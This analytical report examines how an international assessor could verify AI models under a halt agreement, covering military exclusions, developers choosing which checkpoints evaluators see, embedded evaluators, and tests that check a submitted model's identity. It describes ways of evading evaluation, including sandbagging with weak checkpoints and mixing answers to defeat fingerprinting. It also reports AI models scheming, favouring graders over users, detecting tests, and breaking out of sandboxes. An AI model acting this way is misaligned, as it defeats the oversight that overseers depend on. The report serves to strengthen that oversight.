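The other parties replied that the treaty's limits covered land-based weapons of these types regardless of which service owned them, and the United States held up ratification. On 14 June 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to cut its other forces by the same numbers, so that its total stayed within the limits, but it left the divisions under the navy. It also promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of the tens of thousands of weapons that it had moved east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered, before signing.

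The dispute lasted less than seven months. Western governments could count tanks from satellites, and they could threaten to walk away because they had not yet ratified the treaty. An AI assessor might have neither advantage if a government reclassified a model lineage years after an agreement took effect. For treaty drafters, the settlement suggests that a limit that counts objects by physical type is harder to evade than one that depends on who owns them.

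### What AI laws leave out

None of the AI texts below creates an international assessor, so nobody has used their exclusions to avoid one. But the exclusions show what governments have insisted on leaving out.

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for AI placed on the European market. Under Article 2(3), it does not apply to areas outside EU law or affect member states' powers over national security. It also does not apply to AI systems marketed, put into service or used, with or without modification, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by armies or private contractors. Systems not marketed in the EU are also excluded if only their output is used there, and exclusively for those purposes.

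The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion considerably. According to the Act's preamble, a system with both military and civilian uses stays under the Act, and a military system comes under it if it is put to civilian use, even temporarily. Article 2(3) refers to AI *systems*, whereas the Act's duties for the largest base models apply to *models*. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ operations. If the developer sells the model commercially and also supplies a version to an army, only the army's version falls outside the Act. A model that a contractor trained only for an army and never marketed would probably fall outside it too. The Act does not require a government to tell anyone that it is relying on the exclusion.

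The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, goes further by excluding national defence completely. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these respect international law and democratic institutions. Here too, a state can use the exclusion without notifying anyone, which makes both AI texts less strict on this point than Paragraph 14.

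The American framework for testing models before release is harder to assess because the government has not published it. The executive order behind it, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the military, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

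The order has no express military exclusion, but one is hardly necessary because participation is voluntary and the 30-day period is counted back from a planned release. A model that a company uses only internally, or builds only for a defence ministry, may never have a release date. The order's benchmarks also concern cyber abilities, so a model that is dangerous mainly in biology might not qualify.

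According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials described a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state of the art". This excludes models whose weights anyone can download, though officials told companies that they might extend the framework to them (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). During the review, the government would hold submitted models in secure environments with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees would have limited access. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) points out that this would restrict internal use of an unreleased model, which earlier governance proposals had often missed. The restriction would apply only to models that developers choose to submit.

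In August the White House's AI framework was not classified, but the benchmarks and thresholds were (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the framework's text on 1 September. It complained that the government had not disclosed the contents, the companies involved or the legal basis (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government reached an agreement with the group in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). On 30 October it refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, and cited national security among its reasons (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026).

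The framework may not be voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now feel obliged to take part, because in June the government used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the pressure it describes is real, since OpenAI limited a release two weeks later at the government's request. This pressure gives American officials a better view of the leading models, and the NSA wants access to "all" of them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), but it does little for an international assessor. In October it was still unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). An assessor who cannot see a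 threshold cannot tell whether a missing model fell below it or the developer withheld it.

### Civilian models on classified networks

Uranium for a submarine and uranium for a power station are at least in different places. Military and civilian AI often start from the same file, and there are several documented cases:

- In May 2024 Microsoft disclosed that it had put a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a network cut off from the internet for American intelligence agencies.
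- That November the company Scale AI released Defense Llama, which it had made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 on material that included military doctrine. It offered the model only in controlled US government environments.
- In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security customers working with classified information. The company said that these models refuse less often than its ordinary ones when they handle such information.
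- Researchers linked to China's Academy of Military Science described in a 2024 paper how they had adapted an earlier Llama model for military intelligence work, using about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's terms prohibited military use at the time, but anyone could download the weights.

OpenAI has since signed its own contract to provide AI on the Defense Department's classified systems, the Center for American Progress notes.

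An assessor who tested only the commercial counterpart of a model like Claude Gov might record refusals that the classified version would not give. A good test of the base model could still reveal much of what the military versions built on it can do. Excluding only the fine-tuned version from inspection therefore hides less than excluding the base model and everything built on it, provided that the assessor can test the base model without its refusals. The base model becomes a poorer guide if the military adds valuable data or a long period of further training.

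A government can also reclassify a lineage during training. Suppose a company declares Cedar, the strongest lineage in the earlier example, and plans to train it for 120 days. On day 80 it scores 48 on the company's own tests, just under the 50 that would trigger a halt. On day 85 the defence ministry designates it a military project. If the exclusion depends on who controls a run, the assessor loses access to the model just before a halt would apply. The other parties to the 1990 treaty would have lost access to three divisions in the same way. Negotiators could fix each run's status on the day it starts. Governments might then label promising runs as military from the start, but they would have to do so before knowing which would prove dangerous.

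The conditions in paragraph 14 are weaker for AI models because models can be copied. Withdrawing 500 kg of uranium for a submarine reduces a state's civilian stock by 500 kg, but a company still has its original model after a ministry takes a copy. Returns to civilian use are just as difficult to monitor, because a company can train a civilian model on an exempt model's answers and so transfer some of its abilities without moving the exempt model. Safeguards resume when submarine fuel goes back into a civilian plant, but for AI the parties would have to decide how much transferred ability counts as a return.

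An operator can switch the same chips from a civilian chatbot to a military run in minutes, so excluding military work from inspection can also weaken the checks on declared civilian work. If the exclusion had no limits, the developer with 700,000 unexplained chip-days could say that the missing work was classified, and the assessor would have to accept this.

### Ways to write an exclusion

The simplest choice is to exclude all military work, as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty excluded underground nuclear tests. This might be the only way to get an agreement, and the loss would be small for some military uses, such as drone software, which an assessor could hardly check anyway. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as barely verifiable today and expect only limited improvement from five years of serious effort.

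Harack and colleagues think, however, that states could verify rules on training in data centres within a few years, even on their assumption that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes. An exclusion for weapons in the field therefore need not extend to the training of the models behind them. If it does, a state with 150,000 exempt chips could match the two million chip-days of the earlier example in less than a fortnight.

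Negotiators could instead require states to declare how much computing the exempt programmes use, but not what they use it for. Paragraph 14 works in roughly this way, since the IAEA knows how much uranium has been withdrawn. Negotiators could also cap the exempt amount, as another part of the standard safeguards agreement does. Under that part, a state may ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of material from safeguards, but never more than one kilogram of plutonium or similar material in total. A state that wants to process or store exempt material together with safeguarded material must arrange for safeguards to apply to the exempt material again.

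An AI agreement could copy both rules. Each state would get an allowance of exempt chip-days, and exempt work that shared a data centre with declared work would lose its exemption. If the allowance for the data centre in the example were 200,000 chip-days, the developer would still have to explain the other 500,000. An assessor would have to confirm the totals through compute accounting.

A ceiling on computing would limit an exempt programme's size, but it would not measure what a model can do, so the assessor could not apply a capability trigger. The ceiling would also have to fall as algorithms improved, as would a threshold for declaring training runs. Defence ministries would object that even a total for computing reveals the scale of their effort to a rival. Reporting one national figure, without locations, would expose less but be harder to check.

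Somebody has to test an exempt model to learn what it can do. Managed access lets inspectors enter a sensitive site on terms that protect the host's secrets. The rules for chemical weapons challenge inspections provide for it, and the IAEA's Additional Protocol allows a state to request it, for instance to protect commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can still get the assurance they need. Daley envisages a jointly governed secretariat that would compare narrow records of chip use with chip inventories and request managed access when the evidence suggested a violation.

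The host could run an agreed test on an AI model inside the military site and release only whether the score was above or below the trigger. Harack and colleagues propose running such checks in a data centre that both sides have verified, without exposing the contents. The parties would need to fix the trigger in advance, because an assessor who could choose a new threshold each time would need only seven yes-or-no answers to locate a score on a scale of 0 to 100 to within one point (2⁷ is 128). A rival would learn something about the strength of a military programme from even a single answer, and the test questions may also be secret. The United States classifies its cyber benchmarks, so it might refuse to use them in a test that Chinese officials helped to supervise.

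Assessors with security clearances could see more than a yes-or-no answer. But the inspected government would issue the clearances, so it could exclude anyone it found inconvenient. The standard safeguards agreement lets a state reject a particular inspector, but partly remedies this problem by allowing the Board to take up repeated refusals. A government could also ask its own cleared evaluators to certify its military models. These evaluators would probably get good access, but a rival would have little reason to trust the certificate.

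The last possibility is a time-limited exclusion. A state would notify the assessor when an exempt training run began, report its size and promise not to use the model for anything the agreement prohibits. When the period ended, the state would have to submit the model for testing, delete it or publicly request an extension. This is attractive because the state would at least have to reveal that the programme existed, and secrecy about a model usually matters less as the model ages.

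Paragraph 14 is a limited precedent for an AI agreement. It calls for an exclusion to be limited by a period or by circumstances, and the reactors in American submarines run for about 33 years on one load of fuel, so a temporary exclusion can last for decades. An AI agreement would need a fixed end date, set soon after the exclusion begins. Even one year would be too long in Gan's worked example, where a secret programme needs at most 12 months to overtake its rival. An assessor also could not confirm that a state had deleted every copy of a model when the exclusion ended, whereas a submarine eventually returns to port with its reactor still on board.

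## Which versions of AI models outside evaluators have been given

A military exclusion sets in advance which systems an assessor may not see. Ordinary commercial testing has few such rules, so the developer decides case by case which version outsiders receive, when they receive it and what they may publish. None of these tests could trigger a halt, and in the best-documented case the developers wanted high scores. The tests still come closer than anything else to direct evidence of what developers do when they can choose what to share.

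### The best of 27 versions

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. A model with a 400-point lead over another should win about 91 per cent of the votes between them, and a model with a 50-point lead about 57 per cent. Developers quote the ranking when they announce new models, so a high place is valuable advertising.

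Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, assembled records of two million head-to-head contests between models on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the organisers let a few large companies test many versions privately and make only the best one public. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

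To estimate what a company could gain this way, they simulated a developer that enters several similar models and keeps the top score. Having 20 versions to choose from raised the expected score by about 50 points. They also ran a test on the site itself, where two identical copies of a small model from the company Cohere, entered under different names, finished 17 points apart by chance. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model finished 38 points apart, with nine other models between them.

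Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and they acknowledge this. The organisers rejected most of the criticism. They said that they had publicly described pre-release testing since March 2024, that any developer was free to submit more models, and that votes cast after release would correct a lucky score. They are right about luck, since the scores of two identical copies should converge as votes accumulate. But more votes don't help if a company has picked a version that suits the voters' tastes, or releases a different version from the one it entered.

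The version of Llama 4 that reached second place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard was an "experimental" one tuned for conversation. Meta's announcement mentioned this, but the version that people could download was different, and it ranked around 32nd when the organisers added it. The organisers said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests so that people could judge for themselves, and promised to revise their policy.

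Singh and colleagues wanted the organisers to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to set a public cap on private testing, for example three versions at a time. They also asked for a full list of withdrawn models, having counted 205 that had been removed without announcement, while the official list had only 47. The organisers agreed to reconsider how often each model appears in votes, but they refused to publish scores for unreleased models because the public could not check them. Private testing continued, and in August 2025 visitors were voting on an image model code-named "nano-banana" before Google identified it as its own.

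An international assessor could avoid the organisers' objection by keeping every score on file and publishing none. A cap on how many versions a developer can submit would be harder to enforce, because the developer could run the same tests privately on as many versions as it likes and then choose which to submit. Developers needed Chatbot Arena because only its visitors could supply the votes. A test of hacking ability needs no voters, so a developer that knew roughly what the test involved could build its own copy.

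### From high scores to low ones

A developer facing a capability trigger would want the lowest score, and choosing among versions can lower a score as effectively as it can raise one, as the earlier lowest-of-N calculation showed. A low score is also much easier to arrange, because any developer can hand over a checkpoint from halfway through training, while Meta needed skill to build versions that people liked.

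People discovered the Llama 4 substitution because they could download the released model and compare it with the ranked one. If a company used Cedar only internally, outsiders would have no released version to compare, and the assessor would depend on tests of whether two versions are the same model.

Commercial pressure gives some protection against companies showing assessors a weak version of a model, but only once the model is on sale. The company still wants customers to buy a strong version, and customers run their own tests. If the product clearly outperforms the version that the assessor examined, somebody will probably notice. However, the product may not go on sale until months after a halt should have begun.

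Singh and colleagues also found that repeated testing gives developers practice material. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In a controlled experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. A developer could also use knowledge of an assessor's questions to train a model to fail them while keeping its other abilities. An assessor who tests often, as a halt rule would require, therefore needs a large supply of new questions.

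### Testing at the end of training

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, argues that CAISI, the US government's evaluator, also lacks the time and access for rigorous tests.

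Apollo gives three reasons why a test of the final checkpoint is not enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst accidents could happen then. Many risks depend on how the company monitors its models, which nobody can learn from the model alone. And models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo's main example is an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The incident arose during development, long before a final test would have taken place.

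Late testing is a bigger problem under a halt rule, because once the run is over there is no training left to stop. In the earlier example, Cedar was about to reach the trigger around day 85 of a 120-day run. An assessor who saw only the finished model would learn this five weeks later, when the developer already had what the rule was meant to prevent.

The British institute, UK AISI, has described a better schedule, in which evaluators would test a model whenever it beat the previous best on general benchmarks, including during training, and again after major changes such as fine-tuning or adding new tools. The developer would then not control when tests happen, provided that somebody reports the benchmark results honestly.

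### Assessing the whole training run

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine how a model developed during training as well as the final model. Apollo is concerned about scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides this from its developer. A scheming model escapes detection if it misbehaves only when nobody can catch it and if its reasoning is too obscure for researchers to interpret. Apollo argues that both conditions may hold by the end of training but not earlier, so an intermediate checkpoint could reveal scheming that evaluators would miss in the final one.

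The assessments would come in three forms, which need increasingly different skills and expose different secrets:

- **Checkpoint tests.** Evaluators test intermediate checkpoints without seeing the training data. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and return the results, or give evaluators direct access so that they can follow up on anything odd.
- **Data inspections.** Evaluators examine the material and rewards used in training. They might begin with the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently, or with an old run whose secrets matter less.
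- **Process reviews.** The developer shares a log of its interventions during the run, with what prompted each one. If engineers saw cheating, for example, the log would record whether they repaired the faulty exercise and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, or added data to train the behaviour away.

Apollo designed these measures to catch deceptive models, but the process log would also help assessors detect when a developer is withholding versions. Each time engineers return to an earlier checkpoint and continue training differently, they create another branch. An assessor could use a log of these branches to see which versions exist and which ones the developer has not offered. A series of checkpoints would help too. If scores on a hacking test rose steadily from 10 to 45 over eight checkpoints and the "final" version scored 30, the assessor would have good reason to ask what happened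 in between.

Tests that the developer runs itself are much weaker and would give an assessor little protection against selection. The developer would choose the checkpoints, run the tests and report the results, so a dishonest one could substitute a different version at any point. Apollo still suggests starting with these tests because developers could begin immediately, which makes sense for its own purpose.

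Secrecy is the main obstacle to outside access. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits in a sentence, such as an algorithmic trick. Evaluators can work with bulk data on the developer's machines, which limit how much can be copied out. Nothing stops an evaluator from remembering a sentence, so companies rely on confidentiality agreements. These work tolerably well between firms under one legal system but would be hard to enforce against an inspector from a rival state.

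Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how to test for scheming properly, even with perfect access, and that a model might hide its scheming throughout training. Apollo also intends to do such assessments itself, so it has an interest in seeing them adopted. Its case on timing is strong, because evaluators can work while training continues and the assessment need not delay a release. Delay is the main practical objection to testing the finished model for longer.

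### Deep access to one version

Charnock and colleagues set out three levels of access for testing models for dangerous abilities. At the lowest level, evaluators can question a model and read its answers, but learn little else about it. At the middle level, they can take some internal measurements and receive substantial information about the model. At the highest level, they have full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model, and receive comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues relate these levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

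They think the highest level of access might suit cases in which a decision to deploy a model depends on the evaluation result. Under a halt rule, the result has even heavier consequences, so the same reasoning would call for full access.

Full access would largely solve the problem of a developer submitting a version trained to refuse dangerous requests, because an evaluator who can fine-tune that version may be able to remove the refusals and measure the underlying ability. It would help much less if the developer submits an early checkpoint, because brief fine-tuning can bring out abilities a model already has but cannot replace two months of missing training. The assessor would still need to know which point in the training run the submitted version came from.

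Deeper access also increases what evaluators could leak. Charnock and colleagues note that some internal measurements can reveal a model's size and design, and that evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how from one company to another. They expect that technical and legal safeguards already common in other industries could contain these risks.

### Evaluators who saw more than one checkpoint

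In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had given Apollo an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo advised against releasing that version because it schemed so often. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version, in which the problem had largely gone, according to its own tests. Two checkpoints of the same model therefore produced very different results on the same kind of question. The early version looked worse here, so an assessor who assumed early checkpoints were harmless would have been wrong.

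Apollo has also worked with OpenAI to study how OpenAI's models change during training. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that over the course of reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial, error and reward, models could increasingly favour what they believed their grader wanted over users' instructions. Researchers could hardly have found this trend by studying only the final checkpoint.

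In both cases the developer chose which checkpoints to hand over, so Apollo could not be sure that it had seen the most important ones. Access to several versions makes it harder to misrepresent a lineage, because the results have to be consistent with each other, but it does not reveal an undeclared lineage.

### Evidence that the public did not see

Between August and October 2026, staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

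METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

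In this case the evaluator saw evidence that its readers did not see. That might be acceptable for a halt agreement, because the assessor applies the trigger, not the public. But governments would have to accept the assessor's judgement on evidence they could not examine. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another competent evaluator might have reached a different answer. A government told to halt a national programme on that basis would surely ask to see the evidence.

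A company can also give evaluators and the public accounts that differ in emphasis. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup just below a factor of two, which it thought more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true overall figure exceeded two, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two, or that Anthropic thought it might be wrong. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were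 low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR had less access for its October review of another part of the same report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Based on some examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

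Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR saw far more in the project that produced the heavily redacted assessment. When an evaluator has deeper access, its report contains more that the company wants to remove, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness.

Earlier reviews followed the same pattern. In March, METR (2026) had an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its review also covered the redactions made for the public version. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey was small and its questions too coarse. The February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen through other work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not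 examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier AI companies called for slowing development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), companies committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. Apollo warned that this commitment might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

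More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on 18 September. They asked that evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, private conversations with relevant staff, and protection from retaliation. They would let companies redact reports for a limited time and for specified reasons, such as security or trade secrets. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published three days later, recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

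OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) collected the terms for most of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce described its own terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject | What it can examine | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Selected models, released and unreleased, and selected training checkpoints | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
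| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Inner workings of models during training | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

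Apollo has six people inside the company for four months, and METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run, which is considerably more access than a week with a final checkpoint. But OpenAI still decides which models and runs the assessors see. The METR arrangement is the most useful precedent for a halt agreement because somebody could check the criterion "largest" against compute records, whereas nobody outside the company can check whether a "selected" checkpoint was chosen fairly.

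Transluce will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. This is a simple and valuable safeguard because public refusals give readers a reason for suspicion, which the unravelling argument depends on. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the unredacted findings, including those on internal-only models.

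Restrictions on talking to staff may matter more than restrictions on models. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none had access to the company's internal messages. If an employee who hasn't been approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

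An evaluator can test a declared model quite well without reading anyone's messages. Hearing engineers mention an undeclared model would greatly help an evaluator discover it, much as nuclear inspectors needed defectors to find Iraq's calutrons. Employees may not talk freely about Cedar if their employer has to take part in the conversation.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The signatories' conditions remain largely unmet at OpenAI. Companies have adopted embedded evaluation only partly, for chosen subjects and limited periods.

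### Commercial motives and deliberate selection

Meta clearly entered a special version of Llama 4 to get a high rank, though it partly disclosed this by labelling the version experimental in its announcement. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun had not run the project, but his statement is unusually direct testimony that a developer chose versions to suit the tests.

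The other practices have adequate commercial explanations. Developers test private versions to learn which one people prefer, and Singh and colleagues accept this as legitimate. Evaluators received final checkpoints late because models are finished only late in development, and every extra day of testing delayed a release. Anthropic's reason for redacting evidence is plausible, since a rival would learn a lot from exact figures on how AI speeds up research.

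No developer is publicly known to have given evaluators a weaker version of a model to conceal a dangerous ability. That is mildly reassuring, but companies had little reason to try when a bad result did not trigger a compulsory halt. Evaluators might also have missed such a case. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR warned that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the process.

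Companies can also leave things out when they are trying to be open. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. It had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, which was quick but missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the missing transcripts in August, while assembling material for METR, and that these transcripts contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. An assessor who received the July list would have had an incomplete declaration from a company that wanted to disclose quickly, and Anthropic found the gap only because it was preparing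 for an outside review.

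## Experiments on checking which model was submitted

An assessor who receives a model has only the developer's word for what it is. If the model is unreleased, outsiders can't download and compare it as they did with Llama 4. The assessor then needs another way to check whether the developer uses the version it submitted and which training run produced it.

Most of the relevant experiments come from commerce. Many customers use a model by sending text to a company's servers and getting text back. They can't see which model wrote the answer, and the seller can save money by substituting a cheaper one.

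### Comparing what two models write

Language models choose their words partly at random, so one model will answer the same prompt differently each time. A tester therefore has to compare many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of a model and from the interface under suspicion. For each pair of answers to a prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same token (a word or part of one). They then calculated

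average matches within the trusted set + average matches within the suspect set − 2 × average matches between the sets.

Suppose two 50-token answers match at 12 positions on average when they come from the same set, and at 9 when they come from different sets. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If one model wrote both sets, the result should be close to zero, and the tester can calculate how often chance alone would produce a 6.

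In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with about ten answers to each, and set the test to wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest sellers. The test detected compressed or watermarked versions of five models at a median rate of 77.4 per cent. Compression stores a model's weights less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. When one of 13 models was swapped for an entirely different one, the test caught every swap except within Meta's Llama family, where it caught about three quarters.

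The test could also detect brief fine-tuning, which matters to an assessor worried about undeclared versions. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 examples. The test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

They then tested 31 commercial interfaces that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A flag meant that an interface's outputs differed from those of Meta's published weights. The cause could have been compression, a faulty setting or a different model.

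### Sellers who try to avoid detection

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined what happens when the seller expects a check. They trained classifiers to distinguish text written by four models from text written by their compressed versions, using 10,000 training samples per version. The classifiers were right between 48 and 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Asking a model for its name revealed its family at best, and a hidden instruction could change the answer.

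A seller could also avoid detection by mixing answers from a compressed version with answers from the genuine model. When the compressed version wrote only 20 per cent of the answers, the test from Gao and colleagues caught the seller about 5 per cent of the time, which is how often it flags an honest one. A seller could also recognise familiar test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method works reliably for all models against a determined cheat. An assessor who holds the submitted model's weights doesn't have to worry about mixed answers from that model, but if they compare it with a product on the developer's servers, the product's answers could still be mixed.

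Some sellers seem to substitute other models for the ones they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial services that resell access to leading models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They used a fingerprinting tool, which sends a fixed set of questions and matches the answers against a database of known models. Of 24 interfaces from three sellers, 11 resembled a different model from the one advertised. Two advertised as GPT-5 looked more like a much smaller model whose weights anyone can download.

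To measure error rates, Zhang and colleagues set up six interfaces of their own, three that served the advertised model and three that served a substitute. The fingerprinting tool wrongly flagged the advertised model 3 per cent of the time and missed substitutes 5 per cent of the time. The test from Gao and colleagues had a similar false alarm rate, 4.67 per cent, but missed 18.67 per cent of substitutes.

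A matching fingerprint did not guarantee that a model behaved like the official version. The tool identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three sellers, yet the resold model answered about 37 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, against 84 per cent for Google's official service. When one method was used to bypass the model's refusals, its answers scored about 0.67 for harmfulness, against 0.90 for the official service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. An assessor who tested one of these interfaces would have identified the model correctly but underestimated how dangerous the official version was.

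The results also depended on the prompts. For the same Gemini model, the test from Gao and colleagues flagged none of the three sellers when the prompts were competition mathematics problems, but all three when they were harmful requests. An assessor should therefore compare versions on the kind of task the capability trigger measures, as well as on general text.

### Better detection, and its sensitivity to settings

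The most accurate and most recent results come from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Miao and colleagues asked models to pick an item from a short list, such as a letter, a number or a colour. Models pick some items more often than others, and these preferences differ from one model to another. The researchers asked five questions 50 times each and compared the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. They tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and substituted each of the other 15 for each model in turn, giving 240 combinations.

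For the four models analysed in detail, the test made the right decision more than 99.5 per cent of the time, and each audit cost less than five US cents. This average gives equal weight to 15 substitutes and one honest case, so false alarms barely affect it. The test could catch every substitute, raise false alarms in almost 8 per cent of honest cases, and still reach this average. All 16 were also released models, which probably differ more than neighbouring checkpoints from one training run.

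False alarms became much more common when Miao and colleagues kept the same model but changed its instructions or settings. The test flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31 per cent of audits after changes they classed as minor, such as adding a neutral instruction. It flagged DeepSeek's Flash model at least 99 per cent of the time after moderate changes, such as asking for answers in a particular format. An honest developer could easily fail this test if its product runs with different instructions from the copy it submitted.

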